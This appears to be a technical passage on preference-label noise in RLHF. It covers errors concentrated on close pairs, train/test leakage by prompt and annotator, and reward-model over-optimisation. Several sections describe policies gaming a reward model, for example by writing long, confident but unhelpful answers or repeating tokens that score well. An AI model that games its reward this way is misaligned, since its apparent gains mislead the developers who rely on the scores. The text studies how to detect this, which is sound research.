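HelpSteer2-Preference offers indirect evidence that human errors are more common on close pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. Among slight preferences, 56% favoured the second response (18.5% of all tasks, against 14.8% for the first), compared with about 52% among stronger preferences. If the order of the responses influenced annotators, it did so most when they saw little difference between the two.

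Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these differed widely, and then excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 and then to 0.878. Keeping the three most similar judgements would raise agreement even if people answered at random, so the increase doesn't show how many mistakes the filter removed. The filtering also changes what a held-out set measures, because a model tested only on the remaining pairs isn't tested on the close calls it will encounter in use.

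Concentrated errors also make a memoriser harder to recognise. In the earlier dataset where 40% of the subtle half of the pairs had wrong labels and the obvious half had none, a full memoriser matches the noisy held-out labels on all the obvious pairs and 52% of the subtle ones, or 76% overall. A perfect model scores 80%, while the memoriser would score only 68% if the same number of errors were spread evenly. In general, concentrating the errors raises the memoriser's noisy held-out accuracy above its evenly spread value by twice the variance of the error rate across pairs.

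### Whether errors on close pairs do more damage

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that the kind of labelling error made no significant difference to the trained model's performance. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and simulated three annotators that made different kinds of errors. The first flipped labels at random. The second followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with a temperature that controlled how random its choices were. The third added normally distributed noise to the scores and then picked the higher one. The second and third make most of their mistakes on pairs with similar scores. Gao and colleagues set each annotator to the same error rates, from 5% to 50%, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the labels. They then counted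 how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the untuned model's.

The earlier single-feature calculation for robot rewards, which assumes normally distributed differences in true score, suggests how large a difference to expect. At an error rate of ε, random flips multiply the initial gradient on the feature's weight by 1 − 2ε, while errors from normally distributed noise in the scores multiply it by cos(πε).

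| Error rate | Signal left by random flips | Signal left by noise in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 81% |
| 30% | 40% | 59% |
| 40% | 20% | 31% |

Errors on close pairs should therefore do somewhat less harm. When noise in the scores produces a 30% error rate, the labels keep as much signal as they would if about 21% were flipped at random. But Gao and colleagues report that, below 30%, raising the error rate by ten points lowers the win rate by less than ten points, so a difference of this size could be too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. Their result rules out a large difference between the kinds of error but is consistent with a modest one.

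Wu, by contrast, found flips on low-margin pairs far more harmful than flips on high-margin ones. The two designs differ in several ways.

| | Gao and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the true preferences | An 11-billion-parameter reward model | HH-RLHF's labels, with their existing errors |
| Errors on the closest pairs | Close to 50% wrong | Every label reversed |
| What they trained | A language model, using DPO | Reward models |
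| Main measure | Win rate | Held-out accuracy and margin |

The difference in error rate on the closest pairs matters most. Reversing every label on these pairs trains the model toward the wrong preference, whereas a 50% error rate only removes the information in them. But in the calculation above, reversing the closest 30% of pairs still leaves 86% of the signal, so consistent reversal can't explain why Wu's models lost nearly all of it.

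A developer can check whether label errors are concentrated on close pairs by sorting the held-out pairs by margin and computing accuracy in each tenth. If 20% of labels flip at random, even a perfect model matches only about 80% of labels on the clearest pairs. If errors are concentrated on close pairs, accuracy should approach 100% in the tenth with the largest margins and 50% in the tenth with the smallest. The margins should come from a different reward model or from annotators' own ratings of strength, because a model's margins may be small only because it hasn't learned to judge those pairs. The check needs no new labels, and with 8,552 pairs the standard error in each tenth is about 1.6 points at 70% accuracy. It can't detect errors that follow a shared rule, because a model that has learned the rule can prefer the wrong answer by a large margin and match the label.

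### When held-out pairs resemble training pairs

A held-out pair may share its prompt or responses with training pairs. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and formed four pairs from them. If a developer held out a random 10% of such pairs, 99.9% of the held-out pairs would share a prompt with at least one training pair. The problem is worse with rankings, because one misjudged response in a ranking of nine affects eight pairs and can produce wrong labels in both the training and held-out sets.

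A memoriser then gets credit for its errors. If it has learned from the training pairs that a bad response beats the others, it ranks that response too high in held-out pairs, whose labels contain the same mistake. Let λ be the share of held-out labels that it can reproduce in this way. If the remaining labels are independent, its noisy held-out accuracy is

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\left[(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2\right].$$

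When 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), a model that memorises its training labels scores 68% on the held-out labels if none of them leaked into training. If 37.5% of them leaked (λ = 0.375), it scores 80%, the same as a perfect model. Its training accuracy would still be 100%, so a developer with a good estimate of ε could notice the memorisation.

If flips are independent, memorising an error on one pair doesn't help the model predict flips on another. Leakage can still raise accuracy, because a model that has learned that A beats B and B beats C can rank A above C without learning what makes an answer good. What it has learned about those answers is real, but doesn't transfer to new prompts.

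In robot tasks, clips from the same run can overlap. Suppose a developer draws 50-step clips at random from a 1,000-step run and puts ten of them in the training set. A held-out clip from that run then has about a two-thirds chance of sharing at least one step with a training clip. The developer should therefore assign each run entirely to either the training set or the held-out set.

For language data, the equivalent is to split by prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests its reward models on 128 prompts that don't appear in training and excludes duplicate pairs. The difference in accuracy between a random split and a split by prompt shows how much leakage had raised the accuracy. Splitting by prompt makes the estimate less precise, because a reward model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together. If outcomes within a prompt have a correlation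 of 0.3, then 1,000 pairs from 250 prompts give only as much information as about 530 independent pairs. Reworded copies of the same question can also still end up in both the training and test sets.

Information can also leak between the training and test sets through annotators who contribute to both. If annotators write their own prompts, a reward model may recognise their style and learn their individual labelling habits. Testing the model on held-out annotators can detect this, provided the dataset records who labelled each example. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate on new annotators. Splitting the data by annotator can't reveal a mistake that every annotator makes, because the mistake appears in both sets.

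### When a policy trains against the reward model

As a policy trains to raise its reward-model score, its outputs move away from the responses in the preference data, so accuracy on the original held-out pairs becomes less informative.

Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, from a book on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at scoring well on the reward model, but the score stops tracking what people want. The policy might write long, confident answers that aren't more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that happen to score well. Over-optimisation can happen even if the reward model hasn't memorised any labels.

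Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the mildest form of the problem. The learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking a response with a high learned score then also picks favourable noise, so only part of the apparent gain is real. They solve for this part numerically, but it also has a simple formula in terms of clean accuracy c:

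$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\text{apparent gain}} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(c - \tfrac12\right)\right).$$

| Clean accuracy | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, accuracy determines how much of the gain is real, and more optimisation never lowers the true score on average. Experimental results followed this pattern less closely. Wen and colleagues trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimised policies against the other nine. Across the resulting 90 combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different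 policies. When one model served as the true reward, the true score hardly fell as optimisation continued, but with another it fell for nearly every reward model.

All ten models started from the same network and differed mainly in their random label flips. People and reward models probably differ in more ways, so accuracy may predict the performance of real policies less well than it did here. Calibration was a poor substitute for accuracy, since its correlation with policy performance was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The kind of prompt also mattered, as accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N performance on maths, while the correlation for accuracy on the other categories was at most 0.34.

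Accuracy and win rate moved in opposite directions in experiments by Xu, Ye and colleagues. When they raised the share of flipped labels in UltraFeedback from 20% to 40%, the accuracy of ordinary DPO fell from 58.6% to 51.9%, close to guessing. Its win rate against the untuned model, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, rose from 56.4% to 64.4%. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so sampling error in the prompts doesn't explain the rise. It could reflect variation between training runs or a bias in DeepSeek-V3's judgments.

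*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 of them. The researchers then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true score that each reward model reached. Their theory limits the gain to roughly

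$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons, K measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, σ is the spread of true scores and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the policy further brings no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 11%.

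The trend described earlier held even when 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the noiseless ranking. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Each fit has its own intercept and slope, so the errors could have lowered the scores without changing the shape of the trend. The errors fell mostly on close pairs, and by the earlier calculation they leave about half of the signal, whereas random flips at the same rate would leave a third. A perfect reward model would match only 66.4% of these labels, so a developer who expected 80% would mistake it for an underfit one.

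Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored its outputs with the other. According to Lambert, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test model after about 150,000 training samples. This check requires a second reward model and leaves each with half the data. It detects errors specific to one half, but misses a mistake that runs through the whole dataset because both models will reward it.

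To test the reward model where the policy uses it, a developer needs fresh human labels on outputs from the policy after optimisation. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the starting model's responses didn't consistently predict performance better than testing on the original benchmark responses. The developer can also label new outputs from the starting model and compare the reward model's accuracy on the two sets. If accuracy stays high on the starting model's outputs but falls on the policy's, the change in outputs is the likely cause. If it is low on both, the reward model may have overfitted, or leakage may have inflated its earlier score. Both sets need a similar mix of close and clear pairs, because a trained policy may produce responses that are harder to tell apart.

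The labels go out of date whenever the policy trains further, and a few hundred of them can miss a rare failure. If the annotators who labeled the training data also supply these labels, they will repeat the same rule-based mistakes. A policy that has learned to write needlessly long answers would then pass the check, so experts have to label at least some of the sample.
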